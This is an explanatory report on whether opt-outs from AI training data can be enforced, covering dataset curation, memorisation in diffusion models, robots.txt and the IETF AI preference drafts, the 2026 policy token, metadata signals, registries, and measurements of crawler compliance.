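# Consent and Opt-Out for AI Training Data, and Whether They Can Be Enforced

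## How data reaches a model, and where a refusal can take effect

Developers train generative AI models on very large collections of text, images, audio and video, much of it from the public web. The people who made this material, and the people it depicts or describes, may want to keep it out. A photographer may not want his work to train a system that competes for his clients, and a patient may not want a medical picture in circulation. To refuse, they can post machine-readable signals on a website, block the programs that collect pages, reserve their rights under copyright law, invoke data protection law, alter images before publishing them, or ask a developer to delete data after training.

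An opt-in rule requires a developer to get agreement before using data, while an opt-out rule lets it use the data unless the holder refuses. Under an opt-out rule, a person who never hears of a dataset can end up in it, so the rule does not produce consent in the usual sense of agreement given knowingly and in advance. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to the removal tools that accompany public datasets, because people must first discover that their data is there and then work to get it removed. Withdrawal is a refusal made after the use has begun, by someone who once agreed or never objected.

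### From web page to dataset

Suppose that in 2019 a photographer posts a portrait of a violinist on his website and includes her name in the alt-text, the description that a screen reader reads aloud to blind visitors. The concert hall copies the portrait to its events page, a local newspaper runs it, and an admirer saves it to an image-sharing site. Four copies are now online. The photographer can delete only the one on his website, and has to persuade other people to delete the rest. Hong and colleagues found a more serious case. They traced an image of a military document showing a US social security number to a social media account in the person's own name, and found the same image on a separate hosting site, where it would have remained even if the original had been deleted.

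The next step involves a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Voelker and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes crawlers that gather training data from those that fetch a page while an AI assistant answers a question and those that build an index for AI search. Some developers run their own crawlers, while others use Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has archived the web since 2008. A site can ask crawlers to stay away by using robots.txt, a file of requests that they are free to ignore, or its server can refuse to send them the page. Either step affects only future visits to that site. Once a crawler has fetched the page, the crawler's operator has a copy that the photographer cannot change or delete.

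Someone has to select from a raw archive to make a training set. The German non-profit LAION did this for LAION-5B, a public dataset that supplied the training images for the image generator Stable Diffusion. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION's software searched Common Crawl's records for images with alt-text, fetched the image files, and dropped any pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data. It then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, and discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28. This last step removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates, leaving 5.85 billion. Apart from a screen for illegal content, these filters measure usefulness for training, and none of them checks whether anyone agreed to the use. A photographer who writes careful alt-text for blind visitors therefore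 makes his picture more likely to be included.

LAION published a table of links and descriptions, without the pictures. CommonPool, a later dataset with 12.8 billion entries, took the same form. Anyone who wants the images runs a script that downloads them afresh from each address, so a photographer who removes a picture from its site can still keep it out of later downloads from that address. When Hong and colleagues ran the script on 12.8 million CommonPool links in April 2025, 21.4% failed, although all had worked two years earlier. About a third of the failures were dead links, and in 19% the server denied permission. Removal doesn't affect copies already downloaded, and by April 2025 the family of datasets that includes CommonPool had been downloaded 2.2 million times. The link and the alt-text, with the violinist's name, also stay in the table.

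The curator could delete that row, but may not see it as its job. When someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal, a LAION author replied that the hosting website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

### What training does to the portrait

A developer that has downloaded the dataset holds the portrait as an ordinary file and can still delete it. Training then lets the portrait affect the model. A model of this kind is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes these as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes.

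Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise. For each training image x, the software draws random noise ε and mixes the two:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

Here a runs from 1 (the clean picture) to 0 (pure noise). The network f receives the noisy picture and its caption and estimates the noise. The squared error, ‖ε − f(x′)‖², measures how far off the estimate is. The software then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error and goes on to the next images. After enough rounds, the network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture.

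The portrait has slightly changed hundreds of millions of the model's parameters, and every other image has changed the same ones. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million images. That is fewer than six parameters per image, so no parameter can belong to a single image.

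The developer also can't subtract the portrait's push afterwards. The finished parameters are θ₀ + g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ, where θ₀ is the starting point and each g is one push. The software computed each push from the parameters left by the earlier ones, so without the portrait, every later push would have been slightly different. Retraining from the start without the portrait gives the correct parameters but takes the full computation of a training run. Machine unlearning research looks for methods that take less.

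### When a model can reproduce the portrait

Most images leave only this diffuse influence, but models memorise some of them. A model has memorised a training example when it retains the example in a form that someone can reproduce, wholly or almost wholly. Cooper and Grimmelmann require the reproduction to be a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of one specific item.

Nasr and colleagues looked for such copies in Stable Diffusion. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, then examined the cases where many of the 500 were almost identical. They found 109 near-copies, a low rate even for the images most likely to be copied. Of the images they extracted, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person. The rate was higher in Imagen, a larger Google model, which reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images. Imagen also reproduced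 three unusual images that appeared only once in its training data.

Repetition still matters most to whether a model memorises an image. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) planted images in a small training set a chosen number of times and drew 100,000 samples from each resulting model. No planted image appeared among the samples until the training data held about eight copies of it. The models were small and the images tiny, and a commercial generator would have a different threshold. But duplicates are common on the web. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million in LAION-5B. The photographer cannot delete the copies of his portrait that make its memorisation more likely.

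A model may retain an image that never appears in its output. López Amado and colleagues also tested for retention by repeatedly running an image through the network at a fixed noise level and checking whether it survived. Among planted photographs of everyday objects and animals, the test flagged about a quarter of those the models had never generated, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a work, such as the portrait, is itself a copy of that work in the sense of US copyright law, though they leave open whether the copy infringes. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and showed its chatbot reproducing articles, the company answered that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts, which implies that the copying happens when a user asks for it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a model regurgitates a work because it memorised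 the work during training. Their account of the technology is more convincing, and it implies that removing the portrait requires changing the model's parameters, because filtering the output only hides it.

Even changing a model's parameters may not remove a memorised image. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods that delete the few parameters apparently responsible for such an image. Before the deletion, Stable Diffusion reproduced 98% of the test images from their captions. Afterwards, it reproduced 20% with one method and none with the other. But when the researchers searched for numerical inputs to replace the captions, the model reproduced 99% and 72% of the images, respectively. The same search did not produce images that the model had not memorised. The two methods also selected different parameters for the same image, which suggests that no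 single set of parameters was responsible for it.

A developer's options after release depend on how it released the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can filter outputs or replace the model. If it publishes the parameters, as Stable Diffusion's developers did, anyone who downloads them can switch off the filters and decline to install a corrected version.

| Stage | Who holds what | Who can remove it | What stays behind |
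|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer's website | The photographer: the image file | The photographer | Copies on other sites |
| Other websites | Each site: a further copy | Each site, separately | Copies everywhere else |
| Web archive | The archive: the page and the image's address | The archive | Link tables built from it |
| Link table | The curator: address and alt-text | The curator | Images that users have downloaded |
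| Training set | Each developer: the image file | Each developer | Models that have trained on it |
| Model on a private server | The developer: parameters | The developer, by changing the model | Pictures that users have generated |
| Published model | Every downloader: parameters | Each downloader, separately | All other downloads |

### The rights holder and the data subject

Other people besides the photographer have a claim to refuse. Unless he has sold his rights, the photographer is the rights holder, the person or company that owns the copyright or a related right in a work. The violinist is the data subject, the person the data is about. Hong and colleagues distinguish both from the uploader, who puts a file online, and the site host, who runs the website. On the newspaper's page, these roles may belong to four different parties.

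The photographer may license his archive to an AI developer for a fee when the violinist does not want her face used, or he may object when she welcomes the exposure. Neither can decide for the other. His licence does not override her rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers an identifiable face even in a publicly accessible picture. California's privacy law, by contrast, exempts some information that people have themselves made public. Her agreement gives a developer no permission under his copyright.

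The photographer can change the settings of his own website, but the violinist controls none of the four sites and may know of only one. Curators sometimes act on behalf of people in her position without being asked. For example, CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, though any user can turn the blurring off, and Hong and colleagues estimate that it misses faces in at least 100 million images.

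Even a successful deletion may satisfy the photographer but not the violinist. If the model was trained on enough other pictures of her, the photographer's work can disappear from it while her likeness remains. Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got a recognisable picture that matched no single training image.

### Prevention, detection and remedy

People who ask whether a refusal is enforceable may mean prevention (the use cannot happen), detection (someone can show a breach) or remedy (someone can undo the effect). Damages may compensate the photographer, but they are not a remedy in this sense because they leave the model's parameters unchanged. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts technical protections into three related categories, which are controls on what a model can absorb, constraints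 on what it generates, and methods of attribution after the fact. Some constraints on generation are not a remedy, because they keep the portrait out of the model's output but leave its influence on the model in place.

The portrait can have one of these protections and lack the others. If the photographer puts it behind a password before any crawler visits, an ordinary crawler cannot collect that copy. The password does not show whether the newspaper's copy went into a training set, and it has no effect on a model already trained on the picture. Many sites began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023, after the 2014 to 2022 web snapshots that CommonPool draws on. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that online services can offer opt-outs for the data they hold, but that control over data already on the public web "is and will remain much more complicated".

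The violinist might only be able to detect that a model was trained on her portrait. If she types her name into an image generator and it returns the portrait, nearly pixel for pixel, she can show that the model was trained on it. But this doesn't change the model, and other users can repeat her request. Finding a link to the portrait in a public table would be weaker evidence, because it would show that the picture was available to developers, but not which of them used it. Many companies do not disclose their training data at all.

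A remedy can also take effect even if the affected person cannot detect it. If a developer retrains its model without the portrait and writes to tell the photographer so, the portrait no longer influences the model, but the letter is his only evidence. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem among hospitals that train a shared model while each keeps its own records. When a patient revokes consent, the hospital can ask the service provider to remove the influence of that patient's data, but has no reliable way to confirm the removal. A provider that had done nothing could send the same notice with invented measurements.

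## How robots.txt and other opt-out signals work

The photographer's easiest way to refuse is a preference signal, a machine-readable statement of how others may use his content. Collectors can read the signal, but it doesn't prevent them from taking the content. The most common signals are lines in robots.txt, a file engineers designed to manage traffic long before anyone trained a generative model on the web.

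### From 1994 to RFC 9309

Martijn Koster, a software engineer who ran an early web index, proposed robots.txt in February 1994. Crawlers were overloading small servers, and Koster wanted to give site owners a way to keep them out of parts of a site. His version had two kinds of line, one naming a crawler and the other naming a path to avoid. Crawler operators adopted the convention voluntarily. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published a formal version, RFC 9309, which Koster co-wrote.

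A crawler that follows RFC 9309 requests the file from a fixed address, /robots.txt, before it fetches other pages. If the file doesn't exist, the crawler may fetch everything. If the request fails because of a server error, the crawler must assume it may fetch nothing.

The file consists of groups, each of which opens with one or more User-agent lines, which name crawlers, and continues with Allow and Disallow lines, which name paths. A crawler looks for a group under its own name and, if it finds none, uses the wildcard group, which has an asterisk in place of a name. It never combines the two. If the photographer disallows /clients/ in the wildcard group and then adds a group for one crawler that disallows only /drafts/, that crawler is allowed into /clients/ again.

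Within a group, the rule with the longest matching path applies. If the group contains `Allow: /` and `Disallow: /clients/`, the address /clients/wedding.jpg matches both, but the `Disallow` rule applies because its path has nine characters and the other has one. Illyes and Thomson (2026) point out in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* that when two matching paths are equally long, the crawler may fetch the page. It may also fetch any path that no line mentions. These defaults favour the crawler, which made sense when the worst outcome was a slow server. They work less well for refusing AI training, because anything the owner overlooks is permitted.

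The photographer also needs control of the server. If his portfolio sits on a hosting platform, the platform writes the file.

### Tokens that govern use

Allow and Disallow lines control only fetching, which is a problem when a company uses one crawler for several purposes. Google's main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for its search engine, so a site that blocks it to avoid AI training also loses its place in the search results. In 2023 Google introduced Google-Extended, a name that site owners can put on a User-agent line even though no crawler uses it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, describes it as a control over pages that Google's crawlers collect anyway. Google checks the rules under this name to decide whether it may use a page to train its Gemini models or for grounding, which means supplying the page to a model while it answers a question.

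Google-Extended does not cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, which put generated answers into Google Search. Site owners can opt out of these separately in Google's Search Console dashboard, according to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*.

A rule about use is harder to check than a rule about fetching. If a crawler that gives its real name requests a forbidden page, the request appears in the server's log. If Googlebot fetches a page it may fetch and Google then trains on it against the owner's wishes, the log looks the same as if Google had complied.

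### Why lists of crawler names go out of date

An owner who wants to allow search engines but not AI training has to list the AI crawlers by name. A new crawler is not on the list, so the wildcard rules apply to it, and on most sites those rules allow access to nearly everything. The crawler may copy the site before the owner learns its name and can add it. OpenAI published the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023, five months after it released GPT-4.

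The owner could reverse the default by disallowing all crawlers in the wildcard group and allowing approved ones by name. This would disallow new AI crawlers, but also new crawlers from search engines, libraries and researchers, and the owner would have to maintain a list of those to allow instead.

Even a complete list of crawler names in robots.txt would still leave a gap, because knowing who fetches a page reveals little about who will train on it. A rule against GPTBot does not block CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl's archive, and any developer can download that archive.

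### The AI Preferences drafts

About two years ago, the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences to let sites state a preference about how their content is used, regardless of who uses it. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Alissa Cooper (2026) traces the group partly to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to follow machine-readable preferences. The group has adopted two drafts, both last revised on 19 August 2026. One defines the vocabulary for stating preferences, and the other explains how to attach them to content.

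*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines two categories of use. The label `train-ai` covers using an item to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. The label `search` covers applications that mainly select items and direct users to them. Each search result must link to the item's source, and any excerpt must help the user judge its relevance. Generated summaries do not count as search. Permission for search includes training models on the item, as long as those models serve only that search application.

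These definitions omit several uses that the photographer or the violinist might object to. `train-ai` does not cover training a face-recognition system on the portrait, because that system generates nothing. It also does not cover an assistant that looks up the newspaper's page to answer a question, because the lookup changes no model's parameters. Neither label covers a summary written by a search engine, so a site owner cannot use them to refuse one.

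A site assigns each category `y` or `n`, or leaves it out. The recipient interprets this as allowed, disallowed or unknown. Keller and Thomson take no position on how to treat unknown. A developer would treat it as permission under an opt-out rule and as refusal under an opt-in rule.

Several statements can apply to one item, for example when the server sends one and a robots.txt file contains another. Unless the recipient has some other way to resolve a conflict, the most restrictive statement wins:

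- If any statement disallows the use, the value is disallowed.
- If none disallows it and at least one allows it, the value is allowed.
- If no statement mentions it, the value is unknown.

A contract can override the result. If the photographer has licensed his archive to a developer, the licence probably applies despite an `n` on his website. A site owner can also grant permission by accepting terms that few people read. According to a notice published alongside Sasson's article, Meta's commercial terms of 30 October 2026 give it the right to crawl and train on the site of any business that uses its products.

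The syntax is strict. Software that follows the draft treats `train-ai=n` as a refusal, but it treats both `train-ai="n"` and `Train-AI=n` as unknown, with no warning to the site owner. If a statement contains the same label twice, only the last value counts, so `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` means allowed. The rule favoring restrictive statements doesn't change this result, because it applies only between separate statements.

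Illyes and Thomson provide two ways to attach a preference. A server can send the line `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` in the HTTP header, the block of information that accompanies every file it delivers. Alternatively, the owner can put the line in a robots.txt group, with a path if it should cover only part of the site:

```
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
```

The crawler first reads the Allow and Disallow lines to check whether it may fetch a page, then the Content-Usage lines to find the preference about how the page is used. In both steps, it follows the line with the longest matching path. If two Content-Usage lines with the same path conflict, it follows the refusal, whereas in a tie between Allow and Disallow lines it follows the Allow line.

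A page that the crawler may not fetch has no usage preference. This makes sense for a crawler that obeys, since it never has the page. But if a crawler ignores a Disallow line and downloads the portrait, the Content-Usage lines in the same robots.txt file do not apply to the portrait, and the photographer cannot cite them as a further refusal of training.

A preference counts only if it is in force when the crawler fetches the page. Crawlers may keep a copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, so a change can take a day to reach them. The change applies to the portrait only once they fetch it again.

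Keller and Thomson write that "Preferences are not a security mechanism", and they let the recipient decide whether to follow a preference. *aipref update*, a post on Thomson's website, defends this design on the grounds that a site cannot foresee every circumstance in which someone might use its content, and that an overriding interest sometimes makes it right to ignore the preference. That is plausible for a tool that helps blind readers, for example, but the developer who decides whether an interest is overriding also wants the data. Any duty to comply has to come from elsewhere, such as a contract or the EU's copyright rules.

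Even the vocabulary is unsettled. According to a note at the front of the August draft, its contents do not reflect the working group's consensus "either in whole or part", and the data model and the definitions of both categories carry similar notes. Cooper reports that the group has since come close to agreeing on training and, after a more heated discussion, has provisionally settled most of the definition of search. It still disagrees about a broader category that would cover grounding and other uses of content by a finished model. Both drafts expire on 20 February 2027 unless their editors renew them.

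### The policy token of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a shorter proposal to the same working group. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, quotes its main example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Kelley calls the name on the first line a policy token. It replaces a crawler's name but identifies a use, AI training, which Kelley defines as the working group does. Disallow states a preference against training on the content, and Allow states a preference for it. These rules don't affect fetching. An operator that respects them still has its crawler request every page, but keeps the pages out of training.

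The proposal has practical advantages over the Content-Usage line. RFC 9309 restricts crawler names to letters, hyphens and underscores, and the token uses only those characters, so existing software can parse its group like any other. Google's parser drops lines that it does not recognise, according to Sasson, and would discard a Content-Usage line until Google updated the parser. A site with separate groups for 50 crawlers would also need a Content-Usage line in each group, because a crawler reads only its own, whereas one token group serves all 50. Developers still have to write software that looks up the token and follows the rules in its group.

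A wildcard group never matches the token. The wildcard sets fetching rules for crawlers that lack a group of their own. If it also applied to the token, every site with the common lines `User-agent: *` and `Allow: /` would be treated as favouring AI training, and a site that keeps crawlers off its slow internal search pages would be treated as objecting to training on those pages alone. Under Kelley's rule, a file without a token group states no preference. No robots.txt file on the web had such a group when he submitted the draft, so even owners who had already blocked a dozen AI crawlers by name have to add one to state a preference.

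| Company | When support starts | What a refusal through the token covers | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training | Separate preference for each page; allowed by default |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training and grounding, as with Google-Extended | No separate refusal of training alone |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" | Existing crawler rules continue |
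| Anthropic | No date; work has begun | Details not announced | Details not announced |

Reports disagree on whether Anthropic has made a promise. Sasson writes that the company had announced nothing by 30 October. Rijo and Cooper count Anthropic as a supporter because Kelley told the working group's mailing list that the company had begun to implement the draft. An engineer's message is a weaker commitment than the posts the other three companies published, though Kelley also wrote the proposal.

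Google and Microsoft will respond differently to the same line. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, quotes Google's plan to treat a refusal through the token as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended, unless the site specifies Google-Extended itself. Because Google-Extended controls both training and grounding, a newspaper that refuses only training will also no longer be cited in the Gemini app's answers. It can be cited again if it explicitly allows Google-Extended, but this also permits training.

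Microsoft lets publishers refuse training and still have their articles cited by Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. A further setting, DisallowExtended, permits grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in Web IQ, a search service for AI agents that Microsoft sells to other businesses. Dobler (2026) reports in *Microsoft gibt die Agenten-Suche Web IQ für Azure-Kunden frei* that Microsoft has opened Web IQ to all customers of its cloud platform. Microsoft will also accept a training preference for a single page, which overrides robots.txt for that page. If a site refuses training in robots.txt but one page allows it, Microsoft will follow the page's preference, whereas the default rule in Keller and Thomson's draft would treat training as disallowed.

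OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says details will follow once the signal is in place. Until then, the phrase "foundational generative AI training" could be read more narrowly than the definition Kelley's token borrows, which covers any change to a generative model's parameters, including later fine-tuning. Sasson adds that OpenAI has not explained which instruction prevails if a site's token group and its GPTBot group conflict.

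Microsoft is also ending the use of two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as limits on AI use. The tags originally concerned the copies of pages that search engines store, and Microsoft has accepted them as AI controls since 2023. Sasson and Rijo both report that the tags will lose this function on 1 March 2027. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, lists the same day as the deadline for setting up replacements. He also reports that on 15 December 2026 Microsoft will open a temporary grounding control to sites that use the old tags, and that this control will expire on 30 September 2027.

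On some sites, the old tags will stop working before March. According to Sasson, Microsoft ignores all the old tags on a site once it detects a new preference anywhere on that site. If a newspaper converts its sports pages in February, every page it has not yet converted loses protection.

Publishers must trust the companies to honor the token, an objection Abu-Fadel (2026) raises in the headline of *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*. Cooper has two further criticisms. First, the proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft and more than 1,000 arrive each year, yet it may become the de facto standard once the largest companies support it and site owners adopt it. Second, it has no matching token for search, although Google and Microsoft together hold almost the whole search market and could have given sites a simple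 way to allow search but refuse training.

Publishers can already refuse training at both companies and keep their ordinary search listings. A search token based on the working group's definition would still have been valuable to them, because it would have separated links and excerpts from generated summaries. Many publishers now worry more about those summaries, which can answer readers' questions without sending them to the site. The October proposal lets publishers refuse training while the argument over summaries continues.

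### One file and three crawlers

Suppose that in the summer of 2027 the photographer has this robots.txt file on his website:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /clients/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The portrait of the violinist is at /portraits/violinist.jpg. A picture of the photographer, which he is happy for anyone to use, is at /press/me.jpg.

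GPTBot finds its own group and fetches neither picture. The token group permits the press picture, but that makes no difference because GPTBot is not allowed to collect it.

Googlebot has no group of its own, so it follows the wildcard group and fetches both pictures, which can then appear in Google's image search. Google also checks the Google-Extended group and keeps both pictures out of Gemini. Because the photographer has named Google-Extended, Google does not need to infer a preference from the token, and the press picture stays out against his wishes. To include it, he would have to add `Allow: /press/` to the Google-Extended group as well.

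The third visitor is NewBot, an invented crawler that a start-up launched last week. It also uses the wildcard group and fetches both pictures. If its software implements only RFC 9309, it discards the Content-Usage line and doesn't look for the token, so the start-up can train on the portrait without breaking any rule that its crawler supports. If the software supports either new signal, it records a refusal for the portrait. If it supports both, it finds a refusal and a permission for the press picture, and the refusal takes precedence under Keller and Thomson's default rule.

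| Crawler | Fetches the portrait? | Preference on training with the portrait |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | No | None needed, as it has no copy from this site |
| Googlebot | Yes | Refused, through Google-Extended |
| NewBot, reading only RFC 9309 | Yes | None found |
| NewBot, reading the token or Content-Usage | Yes | Refused |

The newspaper's website has a copy of the portrait, and its robots.txt file contains only `User-agent: *` and `Allow: /`. All three crawlers fetch the portrait there and find no preference about training. This includes GPTBot, which did not crawl the photographer's website.

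The rule that the most restrictive statement wins does not help the photographer. A developer can combine statements only if it knows they concern the same picture, and here it has only two files from two addresses. The newspaper could even add a token group that favours training on everything it publishes, including pictures whose copyright belongs to others. Keller and Thomson acknowledge this limit. A preference in robots.txt shows only that a server sent it, and the recipient cannot assume that the server's operator speaks for the photographer, let alone the violinist.

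### Signals that travel with the picture

Some other signals also depend on the site. Content Signals, which the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, adds a line to robots.txt that can separately allow or refuse search, AI training and the use of content as input to a model. RSL (Really Simple Licensing), launched the same year, lets a site link from robots.txt to a file of licence terms, which can include a price. Neither would help with the newspaper's copy unless the newspaper adopted it too.

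A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium published TDMRep, a protocol for EU publishers to declare that they reserve their rights over text and data mining. A publisher can put the declaration in a file on its server, in an HTTP header or in a web page. It can also write the declaration into an e-book or a PDF, where it stays when someone passes the file on.

Photographers can also state their preference in a photo's metadata, using a standard from the IPTC, a technical body of the news industry. Since 2023 the standard has included a field for data mining, with values ranging from permission to a ban on training generative models. The photographer fills it in once, and the refusal goes with the file to everyone who receives it. C2PA, a standard for recording where a piece of media came from, can carry a statement about training inside a cryptographically signed record. The signature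 lets a recipient check who signed the statement and whether anyone has altered it since, which neither robots.txt nor the IPTC field allows.

Illyes and Thomson expect embedded preferences to be effective because they stay with the content, but they don't define a method for embedding them. Each file format would need its own method, and plain text has no place to put a preference. A more basic weakness is that many websites strip metadata when a user uploads a picture, and a screenshot never includes it. A C2PA signature reveals whether someone has changed the statement, but if someone removes the entire record, nothing shows that the picture ever had one. Developers also have to check the metadata for a refusal, and LAION's filters would have treated a portrait that contained one like any other.

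| Signal | Where the refusal sits | Who can set it | Does it reach the newspaper's copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, policy token, Content Signals | A file on the server | The site's operator | No |
| Content-Usage header | The server's reply | The site's operator | No |
| RSL | Licence terms linked from the site | Usually the site's operator | Not through robots.txt |
| TDMRep | The server, a web page, an e-book or a PDF | The site's operator or the publisher | Not for a picture |
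| IPTC field, C2PA record | The picture file | Whoever prepares the file | Yes, unless someone strips it |
| Registry | An outside database | Whoever registers the work | Only if the registry can recognise it |

A registry stores opt-outs separately from both the website and the file, so nobody can strip them from a copy. The start-up Spawning built the best-known one. In 2022 it opened a website where artists could search LAION-5B for their work and opt it out of training. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, agreed to leave those works out of the training data for a later version of the model. By March 2023 the registry held about 80 million opt-outs, many of them from platforms that registered their users' work in bulk.

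Spawning's registry identified pictures by web address or domain. This was convenient for developers, because a program can quickly compare such a list with a dataset's table of links. But registering a picture did not cover copies on other sites. If a newspaper had also published a photographer's picture online, the photographer had to find and register the newspaper's address separately.

To catch unknown copies, a registry would have to recognise the picture itself, for instance by a fingerprint computed from its visual features. The operator must choose how close a match has to be. A strict threshold would miss a cropped or recoloured portrait, while a loose one would also catch other photographers' pictures of the same violinist on the same stage. The registry also needs a way to check that whoever registers a picture has the right to do so.

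In May 2024, OpenAI announced a tool of this kind called Media Manager, which would let creators tell the company what they owned and whether it could train on it. OpenAI planned to use machine learning to identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources, which could have covered the newspaper's copy as well as the photographer's own. The company aimed to have the tool ready by 2025. TechCrunch reported at the start of that year that OpenAI had missed the date, and quoted a former employee who could not remember anyone working on the tool. When OpenAI described its controls for website operators in October 2026, it listed the shared token and its existing crawler rules, both of which depend on the site hosting the copy.

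## Whether crawlers obey, and how sites block them

A preference signal keeps a picture out of a training set only if the site posts one and the crawler's operator follows it. Most sites have posted nothing about AI. In September 2026, about 13% of 668,523 sites had robots.txt rules naming AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* (2026). Its data come from the HTTP Archive, which tracks how websites are built. Some of the rules naming AI crawlers allow them in.

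Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 12.7% of sites, in a sample of 11,100 top landing pages, disallow an AI crawler by name. It reports that another 27.2% disallow every bot through the wildcard group. Zyte, which sells scraping services, concludes that nearly four in ten of these sites effectively block AI crawlers. The 27.2% looks too high. Liu and colleagues found such a rule on fewer than 2% of 40,455 popular sites in data ending in October 2024. Known Agents, which sells bot-monitoring tools, found one on about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). Zyte may have counted rules that close only part of a site.

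### Publishers and artists

The most popular sites set rules more often. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found rules for GPTBot on almost 21% of the top 1,000 sites in July 2025. In May 2026 Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, began to disallow all bots except those on a list. The *Journal*'s list has more than 60 names, including three that belong to OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company. A publisher of this size refuses crawlers partly to start negotiating a license. Liu and colleagues counted 484 sites that dropped their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, many of them owned by publishers that had signed deals with OpenAI.

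Publishers that disallow AI crawlers may also lose readers. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that did so lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). The loss appeared in data on human browsing, so it was not just a fall in bot visits.

A photographer has no such deal to negotiate and may not know that robots.txt exists. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, 136 of whom called themselves professionals. Of the 203, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of those who then understood it said they would probably use it, though most doubted that AI companies would comply. Of the artists who already knew about robots.txt, 38 had their own websites, but 27 of these had not used it. Most often they didn't know how, and nine had no control over the file.

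The researchers recruited participants through artists' social and professional networks, which may have favoured people already worried about AI, so they also checked 1,182 artists' websites to see what artists do. More than 78% of the sites were on one of eight hosting platforms. Only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let users edit robots.txt, and none of the artists on it had done so. Squarespace offered a simple switch that disallows ten AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists there had turned it on.

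### Tests of obedience

In the largest controlled test, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) at Duke University logged 3.9 million requests to 36 websites over 40 days in early 2025. They identified 130 bots that declared a known name. On one busy site, they also changed the robots.txt file every two weeks. The original file closed only three paths. The second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, the third opened only one directory to most bots, and the fourth closed the whole site to them. Eight bots, mostly from search engines, kept their access throughout at the university's request.

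For each of the three restrictive files, Kim and colleagues gave every bot a score from 0 to 1:

- **Delay:** the share of the bot's pauses between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds.
- **One directory open:** the share of its requests that went to that directory or to robots.txt.
- **Whole site closed:** the share of its requests that went to robots.txt, the only file it could still fetch without breaking the rules.

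A bot scores 1 if it reads the last file and then leaves. The researchers then averaged the scores within each type of bot, giving more weight to bots that made more requests.

| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One directory open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training crawlers | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| AI search crawlers | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| AI assistants fetching for a user | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
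| Search-optimisation crawlers | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Browsers running without a screen | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| All bots | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as robots.txt rules get stricter. Their compliance scores are weak evidence for this, because a slow bot passes the crawl-delay test without reading robots.txt, and a bot that made only one request counted as compliant. Training crawlers were an exception to the trend, scoring highest when robots.txt barred bots from the whole site.

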